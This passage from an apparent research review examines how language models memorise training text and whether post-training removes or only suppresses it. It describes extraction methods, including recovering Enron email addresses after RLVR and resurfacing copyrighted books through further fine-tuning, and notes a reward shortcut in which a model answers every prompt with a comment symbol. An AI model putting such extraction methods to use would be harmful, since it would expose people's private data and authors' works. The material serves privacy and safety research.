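To compare the settings, Barmina and colleagues take the rate at which models reproduce training text without an extraction attempt and divide it by the sum of that rate and the rate for document openings. A score of 0.5 means models reproduce training text at the same rate in both settings. For long matches, everyday and related sentences scored between 0.035 and 0.220. Olmo 3 with no prompt scored 0.82, so a test that used only document openings would have missed most of the training text it can reproduce.

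Much of the training text that the models reproduced without a prompt was boilerplate. Of 100 matching Olmo 3 outputs that the researchers inspected, 72 were code or coding exercises. Comma often wrote software licences, and DFM Decoder wrote formulaic notices from old Danish newspapers. But duplication doesn't explain all of this copying. When the researchers counted only matches whose first 50 tokens occur once in the corpus, Comma still had a higher rate with no prompt (6.6 per cent) than with document openings (5.1 per cent).

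This study examines only stages of pretraining. DFM Decoder's extra pretraining lowered the rate of long English matches after document openings from 13.6 to 11.4 per cent. Across its three stages, the average longest Danish match after a document opening grew from 22.8 to 24.1 and then 25.4 tokens. Barmina and colleagues warn against applying their results to post-trained models, which might recite either more or less.

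The study still helps in judging how much RLHF could reduce copying. Chat products always give the model a user's message, so their users don't normally encounter the setting in which base models recited most. When base models continued ordinary sentences, fewer than 3 per cent of their continuations contained long matches, so preference training could remove only a few. Changing the prompt changed Comma's rate of long matches by a factor of about twenty. By comparison, all of Tülu 3's post-training halved overlap in creative writing, though that test counted much shorter matches.

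### Low overlap and originality

A fall in overlap doesn't show that a model has become more original. For *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 26 professional writers to rate expressions in passages of fiction. Half of the passages in the main study came from the *New Yorker* and half from two OLMo models. An expression counted as creative if a writer found it original, sensible in itself and fitting in its context. The researchers compared the 8,618 ratings with how rare each expression's wording was in the OLMo training data.

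Expressions with rarer wording were more likely to be rated creative, but rare wording was a poor guide to what the writers would admire. About 91 per cent of ratings for the rarest quarter of expressions were not creative, though a high figure was to be expected because the writers called only about 7 per cent of all the expressions novel. About a quarter of the creative expressions had wording that was less rare than average. The writers praised "Even when you're here, you're not here", which is made of very common phrases.

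In the OLMo passages, but not the human ones, expressions with rarer wording were less likely to fit their context. Some of a model's apparent novelty is therefore awkward writing, and a training stage that removed this awkwardness could improve the text while raising its n-gram overlap with pretraining text.

N-gram measures also miss copying of plot and character. Chen and colleagues ran the finished Tülu 3 8B on CopyBench, a test of copying from books. The model reproduced the books' wording in 0.1 per cent of cases, but 2.0 per cent of its stories shared more than four events with the original and 5.9 per cent shared more than two characters.

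## Is memorised text removed from the model or only made less likely?

The finished Tülu 3 continued passages from books far less often than its base model did. Post-training may have erased the passages from the weights (*removal*), or the weights may still hold them and the model may only have become unlikely to write them in reply to the prompts researchers tried (*suppression*). The formula for the RLHF optimum suggests suppression, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the weights.

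### What each hypothesis predicts

Removal and suppression can give the same test result. The earlier fifty-token passage had a probability of 0.99 per token, or about 0.61 overall. Suppose post-training teaches the model to open with a comment, and the probability of the passage's first token falls to 0.001. The probability of the whole passage is now about 0.0006, although the other 49 tokens are as likely as before once the first is in place. The result would also be 0.0006 if the probability of every token fell to 0.862, which would mean that the model's memory of the whole text had weakened slightly.

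Counting how often the passage appears can't distinguish these cases, but further training might. In the first case, a small change in how the model begins its answers would bring back almost the whole passage. In the second, training would have to raise the probability of fifty different tokens.

One way to find out is to train the finished model further on data that don't contain the text, then test it again. If post-training has removed the text, the model should do no better than one that never saw it, because the new data can't supply the missing words. If post-training has only suppressed the text, the model may start reproducing it again, and the output should match the original word for word.

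As with any extraction test, recovering a text is stronger evidence than failing to recover it, because a different kind of training may have worked. The experiment also needs a control for chance matches, because further training could make a model better at producing plausible text. Nasr, Rando and colleagues had already recovered pretraining text from deployed chat models in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (2025), so removal was not complete in those models.

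### Email addresses that came back

Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, ran this kind of experiment on 200 names and email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of the energy company's emails. They left out addresses that followed any of six common patterns, such as firstname.surname, because a model could guess those.

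They then trained three chat models with RLVR on 1,052 short factual questions, mostly about obscure subjects. None of the questions or answers contained an email address. Before and after this training, they tested whether each model could give a named person's exact email address within ten attempts. In a second test, they asked for Enron addresses without naming anyone.

| Model | Addresses recalled, out of 200 | Real addresses given when nobody was named | Refusals when a person was named |
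|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 → 10 | 0 → 16 | 86.3% → 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 → 27 | 5 → 65 | 12.9% → 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 → 74 | 50 → 83 | 8.8% → 8.8% |

On DeepSeek-V3.1, recall rose from 0.155 to 0.370, a gain of 43 addresses. Those addresses can't have come from the factual questions, so the model had most likely stored them in pretraining but seldom produced them.

To check for guessing, Zhang and Mireshghallah invented 100 people with Enron addresses. Recall of these invented addresses stayed at zero throughout training. When the prompt named nobody, the share of DeepSeek's addresses that were real barely changed, from 82.0 to 82.2 per cent, so the model wasn't just producing more addresses of lower quality.

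The invented addresses don't fully control for guessing, because they followed unusual patterns that a model would rarely guess, such as a fragment of the name and a two-digit number. Some of the real addresses may follow conventions that the filter missed, such as a nickname or an initial with a full stop. Better guessing could therefore raise recall of the real addresses and leave recall of the invented ones at zero. Guessing seems unlikely to account for the 43 extra addresses, but the experiment doesn't show how much it contributed.

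The DeepSeek model's refusal rate didn't change, so a greater willingness to answer doesn't explain its result. The two Qwen models did refuse less often. For Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that weren't refusals grew by just over a third while recall rose tenfold, from one address to ten, so fewer refusals probably explain only part of the gain. But the figures after training come from the checkpoint with the highest recall, which exaggerates the effect, especially when the numbers are this small.

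Zhang and Mireshghallah describe the training questions as free of personal information, yet their example is a question about a named person's date of birth. Recalling such facts is closer to recalling people's addresses than the phrase "unrelated data" suggests. The study has no comparison model trained on, say, mathematics, so it can't show whether the effect comes from reinforcement learning in general or from practice at recalling facts.

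The result also doesn't apply directly to RLHF, where a reward model that gave high scores to protecting privacy could have the opposite effect. The training had no KL penalty. A penalty might have reduced the effect, but not reliably, because none of the training prompts asked for an email address.

The study also doesn't show that post-training had hidden the addresses. Zhang and Mireshghallah started from chat models and didn't test their base versions. The addresses might have been just as hard to extract from those. The evidence also comes from one corpus and one kind of personal data. The largest of the three models gained the most addresses but had the smallest proportional gain, and the models differ in design and pretraining data as well as size.

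### The same books at three stages of training

In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B on copyrighted books. Meta has published both the base and the instruction-tuned weights of this model, so the two can be compared. The researchers measured *coverage*, the percentage of a book's words that lie in runs of at least five words that the model also wrote, pooling the matches from a hundred attempts at each passage.

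Coverage was 92.0 per cent for the base model, with covered stretches of up to 2,680 words, and between 10.5 and 24.5 per cent for the instruction-tuned model. After the researchers fine-tuned the instruction-tuned model further on fiction that didn't include the test books, its coverage rose to between 49.7 and 80.3 per cent. The pattern was the same for two French novels, although the extra training was entirely in English.

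Liu and colleagues conclude that alignment "hides memorization rather than removing it". Their comparison covers everything Meta did after pretraining, so it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. In Tülu 3, which starts from a smaller Llama 3.1 model, SFT accounted for nearly all of the fall in book copying. Much of the apparent safeguard may therefore be a side effect of teaching a model to answer users.

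The main experiment used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 books by 47 authors. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4 per cent, and its longest run of matching text was 26 words. After fine-tuning, average coverage across the three models was 35.2 per cent for other books by the author whose work was used in training and 48.5 per cent for books by different authors. Some matching runs exceeded 460 words. Google's output filter blocked some of Gemini's answers, so its scores may be too low.

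### Why Cooper rejects the coverage figures

Cooper published a detailed critique of the book study in September 2026. Cooper accepts that the runs of hundreds of words are genuine reproduction and that further training can reveal text memorised earlier, but disputes coverage, the measure Liu and colleagues use to claim that models can reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book.

Coverage counts runs of five words, far below the usual minimum of fifty tokens. The software also splits words at punctuation, so "don't" counts as two words. A hundred attempts at every passage produce about a hundred times as much text as the book contains. A phrase the model writes once counts everywhere it occurs in the book.

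All three fine-tuned models have coverage of 25 to 28 per cent for Zadie Smith's *On Beauty*, for example, yet none produced a run of more than 19 matching words. Cooper counts 24 such cases among the 243 combinations of book and model, with coverage between 20 and 51 per cent and no run longer than 20 words.

The test may also reveal some of the text, because it gives the model a summary of each passage that is about half as long as the passage and follows the same order. Liu and colleagues discount runs of five words that also appear in the summary, but this would miss a leak like the one in the invented example of Frodo and the marsh.

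Liu and colleagues didn't run a negative control with books published after the models' training cutoffs, which would have shown how much coverage these two problems create. When they fine-tuned the models on machine-written stories instead of published fiction, they found much lower coverage. They infer that fine-tuning on published fiction works because the fiction overlaps with the pretraining data. Cooper answers that training on literary prose could simply make a model better at turning a summary into the sort of sentence that novels contain.

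Coverage can mislead because it can rise with no sign of longer copying. Fine-tuning on the machine-written stories raised GPT-4o's coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* from 6.3 to 19.4 per cent, while its longest run stayed at 18 words. But Cooper notes that after the same training, Gemini wrote a 64-word run from the novel and DeepSeek a 90-word run, both too long to be coincidences. Even training on text that was probably never in the pretraining corpus may therefore bring out some memorised passages, though the study lacks a full set of results for these two models before fine-tuning.

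Cooper also disputes that the outputs could replace the books, because the matching fragments are out of order and mixed with other text. Putting them together requires a copy of the book. Cooper estimates that generating GPT-4o's share of the text cost about $11,500.

### What the revised paper adds

The current version of *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* doesn't cite Cooper's critique, but several of its analyses bear on it. One estimates how much coverage arises by chance. Liu and colleagues found an average coverage of 0.9 per cent between unrelated books, and 11.1 per cent between a book and what the fine-tuned models had written for a different book. Coincidence therefore can't explain most of the 35.2 and 48.5 per cent averages.

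The 11.1 per cent is nevertheless higher than the 7.4 per cent that GPT-4o scored before fine-tuning, even though it then had summaries of the right book. Training on fiction seems to increase accidental matches by itself, as Cooper suspected. The comparison also doesn't account for any leak from the summaries, because the models were given summaries of other books, so it can't replace a test on books the models had never seen.

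Liu and colleagues tested for leaks by checking whether summaries that shared more with a passage led to longer matches. They found almost no relationship across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, with correlations no larger than 0.09. This is some evidence against leaks, but all the summaries came from the same procedure, so they may all have leaked a similar amount. That would make every score too high without producing a correlation.

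Text from a part of the book that the prompt didn't summarise is better evidence of memorisation. It almost certainly came from the weights, because a summary is unlikely to reveal the exact wording of a passage it doesn't describe. Of GPT-4o's distinct runs of more than 20 words, 39.9 per cent appeared at least once in answer to a summary of a different passage, compared with 21.1 per cent for Gemini and 14.3 per cent for DeepSeek. One passage of Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children* appeared in answer to 23 different summaries.

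Coverage was also higher for more popular books (its correlation with the number of Goodreads ratings was 0.70). Memorisation would explain this, because popular books appear more often online, whereas there is no obvious reason why their summaries should leak more. Liu and colleagues also stress that the three models' scores for each book agree closely (correlations of at least 0.90). That is weaker evidence, because all three models worked from the same summaries, so a summary that leaked would raise all three scores.

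The most useful addition is a breakdown of coverage by the length of the run, which the version that Cooper criticised didn't have.

| Length of run | Share of coverage, authors not used in fine-tuning | Share of coverage, same author as in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 89.8% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 1.8% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 1.7% |

For authors not used in fine-tuning, coverage averages 48.5 per cent, and runs of 50 words or more make up 5.6 per cent of that, or about 2.7 per cent of a book's words. The fifty-token minimum is about 37 words, which falls within the row for 20 to 49 words, so between 3 and 6 per cent of a typical book meets the minimum. For books by the same author as the training data, the share is about 1 per cent.

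The results were quite different for a few very popular books. GPT-4o's outputs reproduced 68.9 per cent of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and 43.6 per cent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. By the same measure, Gemini's outputs reproduced 41.6 per cent of Yuval Noah Harari's *Sapiens*.

The evidence therefore still supports the book study's central claim that chat models can hold long passages they don't ordinarily output, and that training on other books can make them output those passages. The claim that a model has memorised most of a book holds for *Coraline* and perhaps a few others. For most of the 81 books, the evidence supports memorisation of a few per cent of the text, and for some, such as *On Beauty*, it doesn't clearly show any.

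Cooper's objections also weaken the comparison of Llama's three stages, because the figures for the two later stages are coverage scores. Most of the recovery is probably still real, since the lowest score after fine-tuning, 49.7 per cent, is twice the highest score before it and more than four times the average chance level. Fine-tuning on fiction could account for some of the recovery by making accidental matches more common or by helping the model exploit the summaries. Working out exactly how much is real would require the breakdown by run length for this model.

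### Partial loss

Post-training may erase some memorised text as well as suppress it. After fine-tuning, Llama's highest coverage was 80.3 per cent, compared with 92.0 per cent for the base model. Post-training may have erased some of the missing text, or fine-tuning may have failed to recover it. At its best checkpoint, DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't produce 126 of the 200 Enron addresses. It may never have memorised them, may have lost them in post-training, or may still hold them.

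Researchers could narrow this down for a model with public weights by calculating the probability of each token of a known passage, given the true tokens before it, in the base model and after each stage of post-training. If a few tokens near the start became much less likely and the probabilities of the rest stayed near 1, the passage would still be stored almost intact. If the probabilities fell throughout, towards those of a model that had never seen the passage, it would be disappearing. With separate checkpoints for SFT and preference training, the calculation would also show which stage caused the change. Neither study reports such figures, so the evidence that memorised text survives post-training is much stronger than the evidence about what RLHF in particular does to it.

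## Do models memorise the data used in preference training and RL?

Post-training has its own data, which includes example answers, preference pairs and prompts. Some of it comes from users' conversations or paid annotators, so a model that reproduces it could leak private or valuable data. Models can memorise the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and they can memorise preference pairs if a method such as IPO trains on them directly. They memorise very little of the data used to train a reward model. The evidence on reinforcement learning prompts is less settled. One group found almost no memorisation, but another found that a model repeated some prompts word for word.

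### Following one dataset through RLHF

Pappu and colleagues ran the first controlled study of memorisation in RLHF. They had a large Google model write 6,554 short Python programs that use a made-up cryptography library, so no model could have seen the programs in pretraining. They then used the programs at different stages of training Gemini Nano-1, a 1.8-billion-parameter model. To measure memorisation, they tested whether Nano-1 could fill in a missing piece of each program, using the control-model comparison described earlier to rule out lucky guesses.

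In 1,489 programs, the missing piece was a file path. The researchers had replaced the original paths with 100 invented ones that look like personal data, such as "/User/MeganCollins/Documents/Research/ProjectX", so each appeared in about 15 programs. In roughly 3,500 other programs, the missing piece was a randomly chosen line of code.

When SFT included the programs, the model memorised 319 of the lines of code. After reinforcement learning on other code, it still reproduced 43 to 47 per cent of them. That is less than half, although the paper's abstract says that examples memorised in SFT remain memorised "in the majority of cases". The figures also cover only lines that had passed the test before reinforcement learning. Some had probably only just passed, so almost any further training would have made a few of them fail.

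How often the model reproduced the file locations depended much more on the KL penalty. Before reinforcement learning, the model filled in the invented location in 54.8 per cent of cases. The rate stayed at 54.8 per cent with β at 0.5, but fell to 46.8 per cent at 0.1 and to 12.6 per cent at 0.005. However, the model with the weakest penalty also scored lower on a standard test of filling in single lines of code, falling from 0.507 to 0.217, while the model with the strongest penalty scored 0.519. Some of the drop to 12.6 per cent may therefore reflect a general loss of ability.

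The researchers then started again from a model that had not been trained on the programs, and this time used the programs to train the reward model. The reward model clearly learned them, because it gave high scores to programs with the invented locations and low scores to the others. During reinforcement learning, the language model's prompt contained only the surrounding code, and the model was never given the missing piece. In a separate experiment, they trained two other Google models, Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, on the programs with IPO.

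| How training used the programs | Lines of code memorised | File locations memorised |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.6% | 50% |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The SFT figures come from a model that was trained for 18 passes over its data and scored 0.512 on the single-line test, compared with 0.708 for the control model. Fewer passes would probably have led to less memorisation. The 319 lines in the first experiment were only about 9 per cent of the total, so the rate seems to vary between SFT runs. Even so, the twentyfold gap between SFT and RLHF is too large for a few extra passes to explain.

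To test whether the model had memorised the prompts used in reinforcement learning, the researchers gave it the first 50 tokens of a prompt and checked whether it continued with the next 50. After 70 passes with the weakest penalty, it did so for fewer than 0.5 per cent of prompts. Raising the learning rate tenfold nearly doubled this share in a shorter run. The share stayed below 1 per cent with the larger Gemini Pro, and with other datasets of code and ordinary language.

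### Why a reward passes on so little text

The methods differ in which texts they make more likely. Write ∇ log π(text) for the change in the weights that raises a text's probability fastest. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards*, set the updates for SFT and reinforcement learning side by side, and the DPO and IPO losses give a third kind. Leaving out the KL penalty, the updates are proportional to:

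| Method | Update |
|---|---|
| SFT | ∇ log π(answer in the dataset) |
| Reinforcement learning | A × ∇ log π(answer the model wrote) |
| DPO and IPO | w × [∇ log π(preferred answer) − ∇ log π(rejected answer)] |

The *advantage*, A, is how much better the answer scored than expected, and w depends on the current gap between the two answers. In reinforcement learning, the reward model contributes only to A. The reward model may have memorised many annotated answers, but it passes on only a single score for each answer the language model writes.

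A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit of information. The earlier passage with a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 144 bits to specify (100 / log 2), so picking it out would take at least 144 rewards, even if each carried a full bit. The model would also almost never sample the passage, so there would almost never be an opportunity to reward it. A learned reward can be more finely graded, but Pappu and colleagues still describe it as a low-information signal.

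A reward can pass on a tendency, such as writing comments. In one run with a weak KL penalty, the model ended up answering every prompt with "#", which starts a comment in Python. Comments made up 40 to 50 per cent of the lines in the programs that supplied lines of code, and every example from those programs had a positive label, so the reward model had probably learned to score comments highly. To rule out this shortcut, the researchers trained another reward model on only the file-location programs. They again used a weak KL penalty and found no clear case of memorisation.

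IPO memorised about as many lines as SFT, which fits this account because IPO acts on the words of the preferred answer. Its rate of 0.6 per cent for file locations is harder to explain. Like DPO, IPO requires only a gap between the two answers, so the preferred location need not become the model's most likely output. IPO also stops widening the gap at a set size, which may be too soon for the model to learn an arbitrary string.

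Pappu and colleagues conclude that RLHF is safer than direct preference learning for sensitive data. The way each method updates the model supports this conclusion, but their experiment compares IPO on Gemma models with RLHF on a Gemini model and doesn't test DPO. DPO's memorisation rates could be quite different from IPO's because DPO has no set margin at which it stops.

### What reward models memorise

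A reward model outputs a score, so it cannot reproduce text, but it can memorise which answer won a comparison. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained 25 reward models on overlapping parts of PRISM, the dataset with the question about the South African president. They did the same with a second dataset of about 137,000 preference pairs. Each pair was in the training data of 20 models but not the other five. A pair's counterfactual memorisation is how much more likely the 20 models are to rank it correctly than the other five.

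Most pairs had low scores because the reward models ranked them correctly whether or not they had trained on them. High-scoring pairs tended to be exceptions to patterns the models had learned. People usually prefer longer answers and answers that do what the user asked, so the models had to memorise the cases in which someone chose a one-word reply or a refusal.

The reward models also memorised some pairs because of incidental features of how researchers had built the datasets. PRISM's answers come from 21 chat models, and the reward models learned to favour the style of the popular chat models, then memorised the comparisons that a popular model lost. In the other dataset, they memorised pairs from people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or their topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment.

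Pairs on which the annotator had a strong preference also had high scores. Verhoeven and colleagues consider this a waste of memory, since a model should be able to judge the clear cases with a good general rule and use memory for the close ones. Their results are correlations, and the scores for individual pairs are noisy because only five models represent the untrained case.

Reinforcement learning can pass on habits like these. A reward model that gives higher scores to one chat model's style could push a language model towards that style's stock phrases without teaching it any annotated answers. The phrases might overlap with existing text, but they wouldn't reveal what any annotator had read or written.

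### Problems that came back word for word

Barbero and colleagues found that a model can reproduce problems from its reinforcement learning data, which is harder to reconcile with this account. They studied Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, an open model whose developers applied RLVR directly to a base model, Qwen2.5 7B. They had the model write 100,000 texts without giving it a problem to solve, then searched its reinforcement learning data for matches. The model typically wrote a mathematics problem, reasoned about it and gave an answer. Some of the problems were exact copies from the training data. One was to find the quotient of a fourth-degree polynomial divided by 2 + 3z, which the model also solved.

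They also calculated the probability of each training problem before and after reinforcement learning. Many problems became more likely, and the probability of some rose from 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵. In 100,000 samples, a problem has about a one-in-a-million chance of appearing at least once at the lower probability and a 63 per cent chance at the higher one. A rise of this size would make a problem likely to appear in their search, if both measurements started from the same opening text.

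| | Pappu and colleagues | Barbero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini Nano-1; also Gemini Pro | Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B |
| Prompts | New programs with an invented library; also other code and text | Public mathematics problems |
| Reward | Learned reward model | Check of the final answer |
| KL penalty | β from 0.005 to 0.5 | None |
| Test | Give 50 tokens of the prompt, compare the next 50 | Give no problem, search random samples for matches; also calculate each problem's probability |
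| Comparison model | One not trained on the prompts | The base model |
| Result | Under 0.5% memorised (under 1% for Gemini Pro) | Some exact copies; no overall rate |

The two results may not conflict. Barbero and colleagues measured a training set of 142,770 problems, so even a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean about 700 memorised ones. The missing KL penalty may also have contributed, since Pappu and colleagues found that a weaker penalty led to more memorised prompts.

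The base model may also have learned many of the problems already. By the earlier estimate, an unseen fifty-token problem would have a probability below 10⁻²⁶. A starting probability of 10⁻¹¹ suggests that the problem was short, or that it or something like it was in Qwen2.5's pretraining data. If it was in the pretraining data, reinforcement learning might have made the model more likely to reproduce text it had already memorised, as it did with the Enron addresses that Zhang and Mireshghallah tested, which were not in the reinforcement learning data.

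The study also does not control for the possibility that training on mathematics makes every problem of this type more likely, including those outside the training set. Measuring the probabilities of similar problems not used in training would show how much of the increase was specific to the ones used.

If some of the increase is specific, its cause is unknown. Barbero and colleagues offer an explanation that they label as speculation. When a training step of size η makes answer A to question Q more likely, the log-probability of the question changes by approximately

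η × ∇ log P(A | Q) · ∇ log P(Q)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. When it is positive, training makes the question more likely as a side effect, because the probabilities of the question and its answer depend on some of the same weights. The formula shows that this could happen, but they did not measure the gradients. In reinforcement learning, the first gradient is a mixture over many sampled answers, some of which training makes less likely, so the sign of the inner product is hard to predict.

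Barbero and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 7B themselves on 57,000 problems, sampled new problems from the trained model, and trained a fresh copy of the base model on 57,000 of those. The second model did about as well as the first on four mathematics benchmarks. A competitor could therefore recover much of the value of a private problem set from a model trained on it, without recovering the problems' wording.

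### Detecting whether a prompt was used

A *membership test* predicts whether a record was in the training data, even if the model never reproduces it. Researchers usually report the test's AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen record from the training data above a randomly chosen one that was not in it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Tests based on a text's probability can detect training data after SFT but can fail completely after RLVR. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, included half of a set of 128 mathematics problems in the training of Qwen2-7B, then checked whether the model gave unusually high probability to the written solutions of those problems. The AUC was 0.908 after two passes of SFT and 0.494 after a matching amount of RLVR.

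RLVR raised the loss on the written solutions considerably, by 0.56 nats, but the rise was almost the same for used and unused problems. Researchers who tested only used problems could mistake this kind of general shift for memorisation, although here the loss was measured on the solutions and not the problems.

The model's accuracy did change differently on the two groups of problems, rising from 14.1 to 17.0 per cent on the used ones and falling from 13.2 to 8.8 per cent on the unused ones. With only 64 problems in each group, the final gap of 8.2 percentage points is very uncertain (95 per cent interval 0.8 to 15.9). More than half of the widening came from the fall on unused problems.

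Dai and colleagues conclude that memorisation depends on how closely the training signal is tied to the example's own text. When they studied reinforcement learning that rewards a model for reconstructing a given text, they found that it did leave a trace specific to the texts in the training data. The low rates of memorisation in ordinary RLHF therefore depend on what the reward measures. Rewarding a model for matching a document could teach it to reproduce that document.

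RLVR changes how well a model solves a problem, and Liu and colleagues use this change to detect which prompts were used in training. For each prompt, they compare the trained model with the version from before reinforcement learning, measuring how often each version solves the problem and how far the probabilities of the trained model's answers have moved. On Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the method had an AUC between 0.71 and 0.84, compared with 0.50 to 0.65 for tests based on the probability of a text. With a threshold that wrongly flagged one unused prompt in a thousand, it caught 7 to 15 per cent of the used ones.

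The method fails on problems that the model could already solve. Its AUC was 0.49 to 0.55 on problems that both versions of the model always got right, compared with 0.77 to 0.94 on problems that both sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. This is because GRPO, one of the two training algorithms used, calculates each answer's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. When every answer in the group is correct, every advantage is zero, so the prompt affects the model only through the KL penalty.

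Other researchers look for less varied outputs on the prompts used in training. According to Dai and colleagues, *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on the model's reasoning becoming more stable and less varied on rewarded problems. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar signal, while *LaRA* (2026) looks for traces in the model's internal layers.

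The choice of unused problems matters for all of these tests. In *LaRA*, the unused problems come from a 2026 competition and the used ones from each model's training set, so a difference between the two sources could be mistaken for a sign of training. The 2025 benchmark guards against this by including half of a competition's problems in the training data and leaving out the rest.

### Memorising their own mistakes

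Reinforcement learning makes text that the model wrote more likely, so that text is the most likely to be memorised. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) trained six open models on factual questions and rewarded only the final answer. As an illustration, they describe a response in which the reasoning places Mount Everest in Arizona, then corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer. The reward applies to the whole response, including the mistake.

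Researchers collected false statements from the reasoning in rewarded answers and turned each one into a multiple-choice question with the false statement as the target answer. They tested versions of the model saved before and after the relevant training step. Models chose the false statements 4.83 percentage points more often after training, compared with 0.17 points for false statements they had made about questions outside the training set. The increase was about the same for statements a model had retracted as for those it had let stand. Adding a KL penalty with β at 0.001 reduced the effect by only 0.52 points on one of the two datasets.

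The effect was strongest for hard questions. Atmakuru and Goyal suggest that GRPO is responsible, because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer in eight is correct, its advantage is about 2.6. If seven in eight are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of about 0.4. A false statement in a rare correct answer is therefore reinforced nearly seven times as strongly as one in a common correct answer.

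Choosing a statement from a list is easier than writing it unprompted, so the 4.83 points don't measure how often a user would see these errors. However, the probability of writing the false statements in answer to the original question also rose sharply after the training step. A language model acting as judge found such mistakes in 25 to 55 per cent of the sentences in the models' reasoning.

None of these false statements was in a dataset, but they still support the account of how rewards work, because training reinforced whatever words appeared in a successful answer. If a model recited a pretraining passage on its way to a correct answer, training should reinforce that passage too.

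### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Researchers often summarise the difference between RL and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) as "RL generalizes, SFT memorizes". Here, memorising means improving on the kind of task the model trained on but not on other kinds, rather than reproducing text. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* that even in this sense, much of the apparent difference comes from unequal training data.

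The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct answer per problem did worse, but reinforcement learning had used eight answers per problem. SFT did about as well when it used the same total number of answers, about 138,000. Some 98,000 of these were wrong, but they seem to have helped because they contain correct steps. SFT did better than reinforcement learning when 90 per cent of the answers came from the model already trained with reinforcement learning and 10 per cent from a larger model, Qwen3-14B.

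This weakens the slogan, but it doesn't show that SFT could replace reinforcement learning, because a model trained with reinforcement learning wrote most of the best SFT data. Some of the original gap may also have little to do with reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the reinforcement learning model scored 45.7 and a model fine-tuned on answers from Qwen3-14B scored 1.1. The second score is well below what guessing would achieve, so the fine-tuned model probably didn't give its answers in the expected format.

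Hou and colleagues measured accuracy, not copying, but the number of answers per problem should affect copying too. If a dataset has one answer to a problem, SFT loss is lowest when the model gives that exact text a probability of 1. With eight different answers, the loss is lowest when each has a probability of one in eight. Sampling would then produce any particular answer less often, even if the model had memorised all eight.

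## Can preference training be used to reduce or increase copying?

DPO trains a model on the words of both answers in a preference pair, so a developer can try to reduce copying by making the copied text the rejected answer, or increase it by making that text the preferred answer. Researchers have tried both, and copying mostly changed as intended.

*Mitigating Approximate Memorization in Language Models via Dissimilarity Learned Policy* (Kassem, 2023) was an early attempt to reduce copying with reinforcement learning. It gave GPT-Neo models the openings of training passages and used PPO to reward continuations that differed from the originals. But the reward doesn't specify what the model should write instead, and Kassem found that models could get a high reward by producing blank space or repeated words. Even when the method works as intended, it can protect privacy by making the text false.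 In Kassem's example, the model should change a person's address from "187 bob street" to "12 red street".

### Turning memorised passages into preference pairs

Chen and colleagues give the model an alternative with the same meaning. Their method, ParaPO (paraphrase preference optimisation), has three steps:

1. Find memorised passages. They gave the model the first 64 tokens of a million web documents and compared its next 32 tokens with the originals. They kept the 16,000 passages, each 96 tokens long, that it came closest to reproducing.
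2. Paraphrase them. Llama 3.1 70B rewrote each passage in different words, at about the same length.
3. Train the model with DPO to prefer the paraphrase, y, to the original, x.

The loss for each pair is

−log σ( β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)] − β log [π(x) / π_ref(x)] )

The first term lowers the loss when the paraphrase becomes more likely than it was under the reference model, and the second does so when the original becomes less likely. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) shows that the weight w in the DPO update given earlier is β σ(−m), where m is the whole expression inside σ. The upward push on the paraphrase and the downward push on the original therefore both weaken as m grows.

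As with other DPO pairs, the preferred text can still lose probability. If training makes the original e²⁰ times less likely and the paraphrase e⁵ times less likely, then with β at 0.1, the value Chen and colleagues used, m rises from 0 to 1.5 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.20. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement* and show that it gets worse when the model represents the two answers similarly. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. Paraphrase pairs have the same meaning by design, so they may be prone to this. That would do no harm if the lost probability went to other text that isn't copied, but the loss doesn't require this.

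### Results on a base model

The table shows how ParaPO and several alternatives affected Llama 3.1 8B on the same tests used in the earlier comparison with Tülu 3.

| Method (all figures in per cent) | Web snippets reproduced | Book snippets reproduced | 11-gram overlap in creative writing | Quotations recalled on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Unlearning books, gradient ascent | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
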